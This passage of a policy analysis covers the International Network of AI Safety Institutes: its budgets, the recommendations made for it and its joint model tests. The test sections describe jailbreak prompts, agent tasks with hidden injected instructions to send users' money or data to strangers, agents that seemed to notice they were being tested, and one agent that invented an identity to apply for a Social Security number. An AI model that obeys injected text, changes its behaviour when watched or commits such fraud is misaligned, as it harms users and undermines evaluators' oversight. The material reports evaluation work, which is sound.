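Congress could take a middle course, modeled on the price sticker, that Allen and Adamson did not discuss. It could require developers to say whether a government institute had tested a model and, if so, to show the results. Developers could still release any model, but buyers would at least know when nobody independent had tested it.

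### Budgets and staff

Allen and Adamson reported that the institutes in the network were broadly similar in size, although their figures are of different kinds.

| Institute or country | Figure in the CSIS report | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Most members of the network | around $10 million | annual budget |
| United Kingdom | about £50 million ($65 million) | annual budget, according to CSIS sources |
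| United States | $47.7 million | increase requested for fiscal 2025, for the institute and other AI work |
| Canada | C$50 million (about US$36 million) | pledge for a period not specified |

Comparing Canada's total pledge with other institutes' annual budgets could be misleading. If Canada spread the money over five years, it would come to about US$7 million a year, less than the typical budget. Allen and Adamson estimated that the more established institutes each had about 20 to 30 staff, mostly technical experts, and expected the EU AI Office's safety unit to have about 50.

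NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) confirms that the agency asked for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing. The increase would have raised this part of its budget from $35.0 million to $82.7 million and the number of positions it funded from 28 to 72. The request covered both the institute and NIST's wider AI program, and NIST gave no separate sum for either.

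CSIS described this scope accurately, but then wrote that approval would greatly raise the average budget in the network, as though the whole sum would go to the institute. Some advocates were less careful. The Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) welcomed a proposed $50 million for the institute alone. A figure of $65 million also circulated, which FedScoop reported was the request for AI work across the Commerce Department.

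NIST planned to use the increase to create 44 positions, including 14 computer scientists, 12 information technology specialists and 10 social scientists. Salaries for the new staff would have taken only about $4.3 million in the first year, so most of the money was for other things. NIST also wanted to build places to test AI systems. It promised to use them to evaluate three benchmarks in 2025 and 12 in 2029, and said it would evaluate none in any year without the increase. It planned to look at bias as well as safety and security, so other parts of the agency would have covered at least some of what the CSIS definition left out.

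Congress did not provide the increase. For fiscal 2024 it had allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million of its existing funds on the institute. Szakal (2024) reported in *NIST Budget Update* that Congress had cut the agency's research funding from $890 million to $857 million that year, so other research had to absorb both the cut and the cost of the institute. NIST's total budget fell by about 10 percent, when the agency already had a building maintenance backlog of more than $1 billion. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) that continued underfunding would force NIST to choose between the safety of its employees and its core research.

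Funding was no better in fiscal 2025, when Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, a law that mostly keeps spending at the previous level. Szakal (2025) reported in *NIST Budget Update* that research funding stayed at $857 million and that NIST planned to spend $10.0 million of it on AI. The presentation did not give the institute's share. Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025) still gave the legal limit as $10 million a year. The institute therefore had at most about $10 million from NIST's budget in each of its first two fiscal years.

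### Calls for authorization and the claim to lead

In 2024, companies and advocacy groups asked Congress first for money and then for a law. On 23 April, more than 80 organizations, companies and universities asked Congress to fund NIST's AI request in full, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (2024). The organizers ranged from BSA, which represents software companies, to the Center for AI Safety, which works on catastrophic risk.

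In July, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, published a letter in which leading AI companies asked Congress to establish the institute by statute. According to Allen and Adamson, the companies argued that the institute would bring together experts from industry and government to develop voluntary standards, which would make it less risky for businesses to adopt AI. They also said it could help companies that could not test AI systems thoroughly themselves because they were too small or lacked the technical staff.

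Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, made the same request early in October. The letter of 21 October repeated it and asked Congress to act before the end of the year. Its signatories mentioned the safety institutes that other countries were setting up, and argued that a law with accompanying resources would make NIST's role more certain. Allen and Adamson cited all three appeals as proof that AI companies did not fear the institutes. But the companies were endorsing a body that wrote voluntary standards, and a statute for it would not have obliged them to do anything. Their support is weak evidence of how they would have responded to compulsory tests.

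The Center for AI Policy also called for a law, arguing in November that without one the Commerce Department could change the institute's mission or abolish it on its own. Congress did not pass one that year, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary changed the institute's name and mission.

Congress appropriates money separately from authorizing programs, and it can authorize a program without funding it properly. Authorization alone would therefore not have paid for any tests. The October signatories evidently understood this, since they also asked for resources.

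Allen and Adamson reported these appeals sympathetically but did not recommend authorization themselves. They also did not specify a budget or number of staff for the US institute. The closest they came was to say that the United States should aspire to lead the network, but should commit enough time and resources to "deserve to lead", because influence ought to go to the members that contribute most. They expected the American and British institutes to earn that position through their organizational capacity.

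By that standard, Britain had the better claim, at least in funding. Its institute had about $65 million a year, compared with no more than $10 million for the American one. Even if Congress had approved the full $47.7 million increase and NIST had spent all of it on the institute, the American budget would have been less than $58 million.

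## October 2024: nine recommendations for the international network

In their October 2024 report, Allen and Adamson made nine recommendations to the network's ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Seoul Statement had not given the members specific goals, and their technical staff were due to meet for the first time on 21 November. Allen and Adamson advised them to start with a few projects and agree on how to test models before trying anything more ambitious.

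### Why the institutes needed a network

Allen and Adamson's first reason for a network was that governments had not agreed on the meaning of basic AI safety terms. The G7 code of conduct for AI developers, for example, calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without a technical definition of either word. Two governments could endorse the code and still demand different things from the same company. Shared definitions would make national rules more interoperable, which would help trade. A company that had to prove its product safe by ten different metrics in ten jurisdictions might find the cost prohibitive.

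They also expected economies of scale. Until then the institutes had mostly cooperated in pairs. For example, the United States had signed an agreement with Britain in April 2024, and Britain had partnerships with Canada and France. Ten members can form 45 pairs, so a single group avoids much negotiation, and its members can divide up research they would otherwise duplicate. Kelly had made a similar point in her July interview with CSIS, saying that spending on AI safety was a fraction of spending on AI development.

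The last reason was American influence over EU rules. The EU's AI Act had come into force in August 2024, but the EU had yet to define its requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Almost all of these developers were American. Article 56 gave the EU's AI Office until 2 May 2025 to produce codes of practice on how they should identify, assess, manage and report "systemic" risks. Allen and Adamson thought the AI Office might draw on the network's work if it was mature enough, and the United States could then help shape the rules through the network.

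There was little time for this. The San Francisco meeting was only 162 days before the EU's deadline, and Allen and Adamson expected common test methods to come in the medium term, after a research agenda. They acknowledged that the AI Office might write the code alone, but said the network would still let Washington communicate directly with the office. By their own account, though, the two sides already had a dialogue about developing evaluation tools together. The network was more likely to influence how the AI Office later tested models than what the office wrote in the first code.

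### One scale, two thresholds

In July, Allen had illustrated his case for common measurement with an imaginary safety score. The EU might require a 10 and the United States only a 5, but both would need to measure it the same way.

For example, suppose testers send a model 200 requests for help with serious crimes and it refuses 164 of them, or 82 percent, which gives it a score of 8.2 on a ten-point scale. Country A requires at least 5 and Country B at least 9, so the developer can sell the model in A but not in B. The developer also knows that B requires 180 refusals, 16 more than the model managed. It strengthens the safeguards and pays for a second test. This time the model refuses 184 requests and scores 9.2, which is enough for both countries.

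Now suppose B has its own scale. Its institute asks experts to break through the safeguards and awards one point for every four hours they need, up to ten. They get through the first version after 12 hours, so it scores 3.

| Invented case | Country A (requires 5) | Country B (requires 9) | Tests for each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scale, first version | 8.2, passes | 8.2, fails | 1 |
| Shared scale, improved version | 9.2, passes | 9.2, passes | 1 |
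| Separate scales, first version | 8.2, passes | 3, fails | 2 |

Both countries still publish a score out of ten, but nobody can convert one score into the other. Training the model to refuse more requests may not make it resist experts for longer, so the developer may need two sets of improvements as well as two tests. If each test cost $400,000 and ten countries each used their own scale, the developer would pay $4 million to test each version of the model, compared with $400,000 for a single shared test.

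Without a shared scale, the governments would also find it harder to see that they disagree about how much risk to accept. A and B could not easily tell whether B is stricter or is just measuring something else.

The full benefit also depends on whether members trust one another's tests. If B insists on repeating the shared test, the developer needs only one set of safeguards but still faces two tests. In *Safer together* (2024), a post on the OECD's AI policy website, the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society suggested that members could recognize one another's evaluations, so that a test by one institute would count across the network. Allen and Adamson asked for common methods but not for mutual recognition.

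In 2024 Europe and the United States were already using the same measure for their thresholds, the amount of computation used to train a model. The American reporting threshold was ten times the European one, but a developer could check a model against both with a single estimate.

A shared scale leaves each government free to choose its threshold and to decide what happens to a model that misses it. B might ban the model while A only publishes the score. But designing the scale also involves political choices, especially if it combines several risks. Suppose a model scores 9.5 on biological misuse and 5 on fraud. Its overall score is 7.25 with equal weights, but about 8.4 if biology counts three times as much as fraud. If the threshold is 8, whether the model passes depends on the weights. Institutes could avoid the problem by reporting each risk separately and letting governments choose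 the weights.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, favored much the same limit on the network's role as Allen. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, they called the acceptable level of risk a question of values more than evidence, and thought the network should not address it.

But governments had already promised to go further. In *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, Alex Petropoulos reported that countries and companies at the Seoul summit had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including the point at which a model's abilities could pose severe risks without measures to reduce them. The two positions are compatible if governments agree on a minimum and each remains free to demand more.

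### What the institutes had in common

To judge whether the members could work together, Allen and Adamson went through their public statements and listed nine functions that a safety institute might have:

1. researching AI safety tools
2. developing evaluation tools and sharing them
3. testing AI systems
4. publishing safety standards and guidelines
5. telling the public about its research and guidelines
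6. bringing researchers, experts and other interested groups together in consortia
7. encouraging other countries to adopt safety guidelines
8. investigating breaches of domestic regulations
9. encouraging AI innovation at home

Most members planned to focus on the first seven, and only the EU's AI Office would act as a regulator. Allen and Adamson saw this overlap as a strong basis for cooperation. Some members already had tools to share, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, which test language models.

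Much of the overlap was still only planned. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the EU were still hiring and setting priorities, and Kenya and Australia had not said clearly whether they would create an institute. The institutes also had different parent bodies. The American one belonged to a measurement agency, the British one to a government department, the South Korean one to a publicly funded research organization and the Singaporean one to a university center. Allen and Adamson thought these differences might affect what each could contribute.

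Petropoulos doubted that the AI Office belonged in the group. The office had the broadest duties of any member, and more than 104 days after its launch it still had no chief scientist or head of its safety unit. He also thought it might struggle to win companies' trust while enforcing the law against them. He suggested that it concentrate on regulation and leave risk assessment to a new scientific body, perhaps as part of a European "CERN for AI".

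Allen and Adamson wanted American officials to hold discussions with the AI Office because it would write rules for American companies. Petropoulos worried about the same regulatory power, because a company may hesitate to reveal a weakness to a regulator that can penalize it. A network that includes a regulator is better suited to discussing rules than to exchanging companies' secrets.

### Goals: a few projects and two early deadlines

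The first three of the nine questions were about what the network should achieve, what it should produce and when. On the first, Allen and Adamson advised members to choose a few projects and do them well. The institutes were too small to cooperate on every part of AI safety, and the law might prevent some of them from sharing sensitive information about models. Members should begin with a research agenda, favoring subjects where their functions and expertise overlapped most and they could produce something useful soon.

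Common methods for testing would come next. Allen and Adamson did not expect every institute to set the same requirements, but they wanted all of them to mean the same thing by terms such as red-teaming. It makes sense to settle this before joint tests begin. One institute's red team might spend two days typing questions into a public chatbot, while another's spends two weeks on a version with the safeguards switched off. Both could report that red-teaming found no serious problem, but the second report would be much stronger evidence.

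For deliverables, CSIS proposed a public statement of the network's mission, research agenda, working methods and relations with other international bodies. The statement could also list the specific risks that members would test for. The members did issue a joint statement in San Francisco, which the Government of Canada published as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

Allen and Adamson proposed two deadlines, the November meeting and the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Their report came out 22 days before the November meeting, which left enough time to finish a statement but not to develop a test. The Paris summit followed less than three months later. The deadlines therefore favored documents over technical results, at least at first. Allen and Adamson accepted this because they wanted to keep up the momentum from Seoul.

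The CSIS recommendations did not specify the few projects members should choose, but Adan and colleagues proposed picking work that was urgent, suited the institutes' skills and would gain from cooperation. They said standards, information sharing and evaluations met these criteria particularly well.

Within standards, they singled out companies' safety frameworks, which set out the precautions a developer will take as its models become more capable. Several companies had promised at Seoul to publish one by the Paris summit, but there was little agreement on what a good framework should contain. Adan and colleagues knew of only three published frameworks, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The institutes could test whether a given precaution reduced a risk, describe what a complete framework would cover and find ways to check that companies kept their commitments. The project was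 well chosen because it had the same February deadline as the one Allen and Adamson suggested and needed no access to unreleased models.

Adan and colleagues also considered in more detail what institutes should share and what they should keep secret. They thought it fairly safe for institutes to share how they were set up, which models they thought needed testing, their testing software and their definitions of an AI incident. They adapted these examples from a then-unpublished paper, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025). An institute might want to withhold details of how a company had built its model, or techniques for getting the best performance out of one, because a rival could use them to build a more powerful system.

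Whether to share test results was a harder question. Sharing them would save other institutes from repeating the work and inform members without access to the model. But a company might refuse a voluntary test if it knew ten governments would read the results, and findings about cyberattacks might concern national security. Allen and Adamson only briefly mentioned legal limits on sharing, although their hope of avoiding duplicated work depends on how much members can tell one another.

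### Mechanisms: meetings, roles and summits

The next four questions were about how the network would work. Allen and Adamson suggested meetings at regular intervals, perhaps every six months. They thought research exchanges would be a good start because they were relatively cheap. Annual conferences and shared digital platforms could follow as the network matured.

Kelly expected some guidance to be out of date within six months. Adan and colleagues proposed working groups, which could continue between the meetings. Some would be permanent and deal with subjects such as safety incidents. Others would have a single task, such as designing one evaluation, and would close when they finished it. Each group would include only the members with the relevant interest and skills, so the network's work would not be limited to what all ten members could do. Unlike Allen and Adamson, Adan and colleagues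 also proposed a joint fund, partly to help members that could not afford to take part.

Allen and Adamson thought it was too early to assign members fixed roles. They worried that having every member lead its own project would scatter the network's effort and burden institutes that were not ready. They preferred to draw on each member's comparative advantage in expertise, capacity and funding. The United States, Britain and Singapore would take on more for now, while countries such as Kenya and Australia contributed in specialized ways. Kelly had already given examples of such strengths in her CSIS interview, praising Canadian researchers' work on reducing risks and Singapore's on detecting synthetic content.

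Members could also specialize in whatever the others neglect. According to Communications of the ACM, an adviser to the Canadian institute later said that it was focusing on synthetic content because the subject had not received enough attention. Dividing work by comparative advantage makes the best use of existing skills, but it can leave gaps where no member has the skills. The network would need to watch for such gaps and could record them in its research agenda.

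Specialization carries a risk that Allen and Adamson did not discuss. The Future Society warned in *Safer together* that institutes could depend on one another for critical work and then lose it after a change of government or a diplomatic quarrel. If only the American institute could test for biological misuse, for example, the other nine would have no replacement for those tests if Washington withdrew. That was a real possibility in October 2024, because the United States was about to elect a president and its institute had no basis in law. For the most dangerous risks, having two institutes able to run the same tests is probably worth some duplication.

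The sixth question was whether the institutes should keep using the international AI summits, and Allen and Adamson advised them to do so for as long as the summits continued. The agenda had already widened in Seoul, and safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. They thought the wider agenda might even help, since the institutes could present safety there as a source of trust and adoption.

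The Center for AI Policy drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same trend in *A Recommendation for the First Meeting of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), published six days before the CSIS report. The center urged members to press their leaders to make safety the focus of the summits again. It argued that countries could deal with subjects such as culture and the future of work at home, but that without a common approach to safety, each would face risks from the country with the weakest precautions.

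This may be too much to ask of the institutes. Their experts could give leaders good evidence about the risks, but their directors worked for the same governments that had agreed to widen the agenda, and a director can brief a minister in private more easily than lead a campaign. Allen and Adamson's advice was easier to follow, but it relied on the hosts of future summits to give safety a useful place on a crowded program.

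### Who should lead

By default, the network had no leader and either made decisions by consensus or let each member opt in. Allen and Adamson saw drawbacks in every arrangement. Consensus builds goodwill but makes it hard to act. A single leader may seem unfair, and a rotating one may achieve little and favor its own interests during its term. As a long-term solution, they proposed giving members influence in proportion to their contributions, with the United States and Britain in the lead, and they expected this to encourage other members to invest more.

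This works better for some decisions than for others. If Britain pays for most of a research project, it is reasonable for Britain to choose the subject. But a common test method is useful only if governments adopt it, and the network had no power to make them. If the United States and Britain overruled the EU on how to measure cyber risk, the AI Office could write its own method into European rules, and American companies would face the separate scales that the network was supposed to prevent. Decisions about test methods therefore need consensus at least among the governments with the most important markets and regulators.

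Allen and Adamson also gave no formula for measuring contributions, and the choice of measure could change which country ranked first, since Britain led in funding but most of the top developers were American. Petropoulos expected Britain to keep its lead because of its early start, its funding and the experts it had hired. Some AI companies had told his think tank that they worked with the British institute because it did the best work, though he described this as anecdotal. He thought the American institute could become a key player if it secured long-term funding and support from both parties.

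Adan and colleagues suggested a compromise with a small secretariat. Britain and the United States would probably hold its permanent seats, and one to three other members would join them in rotation. The secretariat would organize meetings and pass on information, which the American and British institutes were already doing informally. The core members would still make the decisions, each with full voting rights. This would give the two largest contributors more influence over the daily work but no power to overrule everyone else.

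In *Safer together*, The Future Society compared three kinds of secretariat:

- One that rotates among members, as the G7 presidency does, shares influence widely, but priorities may drift and experience may be lost with every change.
- A permanent office in one country is more stable, although other members may suspect the host of dominating.
- An office inside the United Nations or the OECD would have wider legitimacy and could collect contributions in proportion to national income. It would probably be slower, and it might pay less attention to the most advanced models.

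Allen and Adamson did not recommend a secretariat of any kind. But they preferred leadership by the largest contributors, a more centralized arrangement than the decentralized network Kelly had wanted in July.

### Strategy: technical help for other organizations

The last two questions concerned the network's relationship to other international bodies. The G7, the OECD, the United Nations and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) were already working on AI, and all needed time from the same few government experts. Allen and Adamson advised the network to avoid repeating these bodies' work and to offer the technical skill the bodies lacked. The G7 code of conduct, for example, tells developers to find, evaluate and reduce risks but gives little guidance on how. The G7 had asked the OECD to help fill in the details, and Allen and Adamson thought both would benefit from the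 institutes' testing tools.

Other researchers broadly agreed but differed on how close these relationships should be. Adan and colleagues thought the network could offer UN bodies speed and expertise and gain legitimacy in return. *Safer together* recommended working with the UN selectively, so that the network kept its independence and technical focus. It also said the UN should not rely on the institutes so heavily that countries without one lost their voice.

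New America's *To Achieve Global AI Cooperation, We Need Multidisciplinary Dialogues* called for separate meetings alongside the network for civil society, universities, policymakers and businesses. The proposal was inspired by the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons. These meetings would fit well with the CSIS plan because they would let a network of technical staff stay small without excluding everyone else from the wider debate.

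Formal standards are a harder case. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, examined the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The committee had 39 participating members and had published 31 standards, but it typically revises each one only every five years. Fort thought the institutes could advise their countries' representatives on the committee, most of whom lacked deep expertise in AI. The institutes could also agree on standards among themselves first and submit them to the committee later, which would let the network move quickly without claiming to speak for the whole world.

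### Who should be allowed to join

Allen and Adamson said the network should be open to more countries. AI risks cross borders, and developing countries might notice dangers that the existing members and their companies had missed. But newcomers without technical expertise would make cooperation harder and slow the group down. Allen and Adamson suggested that applicants show they could contribute, for instance by having a minimum level of expertise and capacity. Other countries could work with the network through organizations such as the OECD or the G20.

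The founding members had not passed such a test. Kenya joined in September 2024 without having signed the Seoul Statement, and it had not made clear whether it would create an institute. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but took part only through the EU. A strict capacity rule could therefore have turned away an applicant as well prepared as some existing members. Such a rule would also make it harder to hear from the developing countries whose views Allen and Adamson wanted, unless members first helped those countries build expertise, as Kelly had hoped the network would.

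To examine the same choice between openness and speed, Fort compared three groups that could write safety standards. She rated each on how fast it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work, and how much expertise it had.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed at Seoul | High | Low | High | safety thresholds for frontier models |
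| United States and China, possibly with the Seoul countries | Medium | Medium | High | plans for responding to incidents |
| Members of the ISO committee | Low | High | Low | shared methods for studying how models work inside |

The ratings are Fort's judgments, and she gave no numerical basis for them. Her main point, that one group need not do everything, holds without one. A small group can develop a difficult test, and a larger one can decide whether to adopt it. Allen and Adamson treated membership mostly as a yes-or-no question, although their idea of partnerships with other organizations partly resembled Fort's approach.

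Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership. Countries with an established institute would be core members, with votes and access to everything the network shared. Countries just beginning work on AI safety would be associates, who could join working groups and see some of the shared material but could not vote. Observers would include other governments, universities, companies and international organizations, and would help with particular projects. Compared with a single entry test, this would give a country like Kenya a place from the start and core membership to work toward. However, somebody would have to decide each country's level, and some countries would resent the decision.

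Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* raised another possibility, that neighboring countries might form a regional institute. The EU already represented its members this way. Regional institutes would partly address Allen and Adamson's concern about capacity, since several small countries could jointly pay for one competent team.

Allen and Adamson did not discuss China, the most important country outside the network. If Chinese developers and regulators did not use a shared scale, it would not cover a large share of the world's advanced models. Adan and colleagues thought that existing members might accept China as an associate, or invite particular Chinese researchers and institutions as observers. One candidate was the Shanghai AI Lab, which had built a safety benchmark that tested whether models would help with biological, chemical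 and cyber weapons. They favored trying this in short projects, so that a failed partnership would end with the project.

They also proposed letting AI companies join some working groups as observers, if the companies kept their existing safety promises and had no hand in setting the network's priorities. But they advised against giving the whole network access to models before release. Ten institutes with uneven computer security would be more likely to leak a company's secrets than two, and companies might not want to hand unreleased models to a group that included a regulator. The joint tests of open-source models that Kelly had suggested in July would avoid most of these problems, because any institute can download and test such a model without asking the developer.

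## November 2024 to 2026: what the network did

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. CSIS had announced 21 and 22 November, but the US government's fact sheet, which NIST published on 20 November as *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, says the two-day meeting was opening that day. Adan and colleagues had also expected 20 and 21 November. By July 2026 the membership was unchanged, and the members had run three joint tests, renamed the network and agreed on their first guidance for evaluators.

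### The San Francisco meeting

All ten founding members agreed on a mission statement, and the US institute became the network's first chair. The statement describes a forum where technical experts would develop a common understanding of AI risks and ways to reduce them. It lists four priorities: research, best practices for testing, common approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results, and wider inclusion and information sharing. These priorities cover almost everything a safety institute does, but the agenda for the two-day meeting was narrower, with sessions on synthetic content, the testing of foundation models and risk assessment. According to slides by Korea AISI, these three subjects became the network's working tracks.

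Synthetic content attracted the money. The members published a research agenda on techniques for showing where digital content comes from, and on safeguards that stop models from producing harmful material such as child sexual abuse images. Governments and philanthropies committed "more than $11 million" in response:

- USAID, the American aid agency, set aside $3.8 million for that fiscal year.
- South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years.
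- Australia was investing about $1.4 million a year.
- The Knight Foundation promised $3 million, the AI Safety Fund $1 million and the Omidyar Network $250,000.

The total is about $11.3 million counting one year of Korean and Australian funding, and $16.7 million counting all four years of Korean funding. Research would get less than the headline figure because USAID also intended its share to pay for training and the use of safe AI in partner countries.

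Research on synthetic content was a sensible first project for ten institutes of uneven strength. Much of it can be done without access to unreleased models, and few governments would object to its aims.

The members' joint statement on risk assessment was less useful. It called for assessments to be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible, but left members to work out later how to apply these terms. Allen and Adamson had criticized the G7 code of conduct for similar vagueness.

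### One model, three different scores

In October and November, before the meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly ran three public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download. Their experts met every week to compare notes. They wanted to learn how to test together, so they accepted that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new about the model. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the results.

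On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American institute measured 96.4 percent accuracy, the British 94.8 percent and the Singaporean 89.9 percent. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing their code and reading one another's transcripts, they traced the gap to the maximum length of a reply and the way a program extracted the final answer from the text. If a reply runs out of space before the model states its answer, the program may mark correct reasoning as wrong. After the institutes aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

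The gap on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer, arose instead because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and gave detailed instructions tuned to the benchmark, while the other two gave basic instructions.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | none | yes | 82.7 |
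| Singapore | four | no | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | none | no | 73.3 |

An F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's answer that is correct, with recall, the share of the correct answer that the model gives. Suppose the correct answer has four words, and the model gives those four plus four extra words. Precision is 50 percent and recall is 100 percent. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, or about 67 percent. A prompt that makes the model answer more briefly can therefore raise its score without improving its reading.

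If the pass mark had been 80, Llama would have passed the American test and failed the other two. Allen had argued that countries could share a scale and set their own thresholds. But these three governments used the same model, benchmark and scoring formula and still got scores more than nine points apart. A shared scale also has to specify how much help the tester gives the model.

Only the American institute ran the last benchmark, which covers 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages with less training data, such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the American testers had written their reasoning examples in English, and the members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

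### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next joint test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* on 10 February 2025, in time for the AI Action Summit in Paris. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a full account and lists nine participants, every member of the network except the United States.

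The testers chose two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The complete English set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts, though they translated only part of the set into some languages. Singapore ran the tests, and a separate AI model judged whether each reply was acceptable. Staff who knew the language then graded the replies, and their grades were used where the two differed.

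On average, the graders accepted 85.1 percent of one model's replies and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model replied acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, both models unexpectedly did worse in English than in some other languages.

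The AI judge was unreliable in some languages. Its ratings differed from the human graders' on 18.9 percent of Japanese replies, 15 percent of Telugu replies and 10.6 percent of Mandarin replies. Often the judge had accepted a reply because it opened with a warning, even though harmful information followed. Two countries could therefore rate the same replies differently if one used the AI judge and the other used human graders.

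The Canadian team found a problem that better grading cannot solve. One of the prompts asking the model to infringe copyright concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was legal there. A refusal would be overcautious in Canada but could be correct in a country where copyright lasts longer. Governments cannot simply agree on a measurement here and then choose their own thresholds, because the correct mark for a reply depends on national law.

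These results are only indicative. The main figures come from one run per language, and most languages had few graders.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The network published its third test, on agents, in July 2025. The same nine members took part, again without the United States. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands. Singapore led the one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the one on cyberattacks.

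For the fraud and leaks strand, the testers gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password.

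The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. These rates are far below those in the language test, but the models and tasks were different. The pass rate also reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail by refusing an innocent task or by being unable to carry it out. In English, agents failed to complete about 30 percent of the innocent tasks.

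The smaller model's pass rate on tasks about sensitive information was about eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team, which graded the Farsi results, concluded from the transcripts that the model was no more careful in Farsi. It was worse at using the tools, so it often could not finish the harmful action. A regulator who saw only the pass rates could easily conclude that the model was more careful in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable in it.

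Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. One AI judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23 to 41 percent. Both were usually more lenient. People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. In at least seven cases in English, agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation, which matters because an agent that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. One agent invented an identity, applied for a Social Security number with it and added a warning to use such simulations ethically.

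In the cyber strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two more unnamed models on 119 hacking challenges, 40 of them professional-level. The United States did not take part, but the testers used its institute's implementation of those 40 challenges. Each agent normally had ten attempts at a challenge. The testers then changed one setting at a time, such as the prompt, the tools or the amount of text the agent could process.

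Most of these changes made little difference. Doubling the text limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (the short pieces into which models divide text) brought almost no extra successes. Changing the prompt had no significant effect either, although prompt changes had moved the SQuAD2.0 scores by several points in 2024. How closely institutes must match their methods therefore seems to depend on the test, and they can find out with a small trial beforehand, as Seah and colleagues recommend. The detailed results in their report show the first model doing worse as the randomness setting rose, but the summary attributes this decline to the second model.

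Repeating the challenges mattered more. Of the 79 easier challenges, the first model solved 39 in some attempts but not others, and the second did the same with 45. Two institutes that each gave a model one attempt could honestly report opposite results for about half of these challenges. The testers found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then leveled off, a practical lesson that any country that wants others to trust its results could apply with little effort.

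### A new name and a British coordinator

A week after the San Francisco meeting, Hersey (2024) reported concerns about the US institute's future in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*. The institute had led the first joint test but was not listed as a participant in the next two. Korea AISI noted that the network's chair remained undecided from the Paris summit until July 2025. By then, the US institute had become CAISI and the UK institute had become the AI Security Institute.

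The Americans did attend the next directors' meeting, in Vancouver in July 2025. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) listed every member there except Kenya, which had contributed fraud tasks to the agent test. In *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, the head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025) that the members had agreed to keep working together despite their governments' different approaches, and that Britain would take over leadership from the United States after November. Someone had also proposed a new name for the network, but some members objected.

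They had changed their minds by December, when CAISI hosted the members in San Diego. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) confirmed that the group had been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator and the same ten members. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out that the new name omitted the word "safety".

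The new name suits the three joint tests, which were mainly about method. But two of them used safety problems to study it, and a network for measurement has less reason to choose such problems. The two leading members also explained the network's purpose differently. British officials talked about public trust. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American aims were to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members can agree on how many times to repeat a test without settling that difference, which may be one reason the network lasted.

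### The first common guidance

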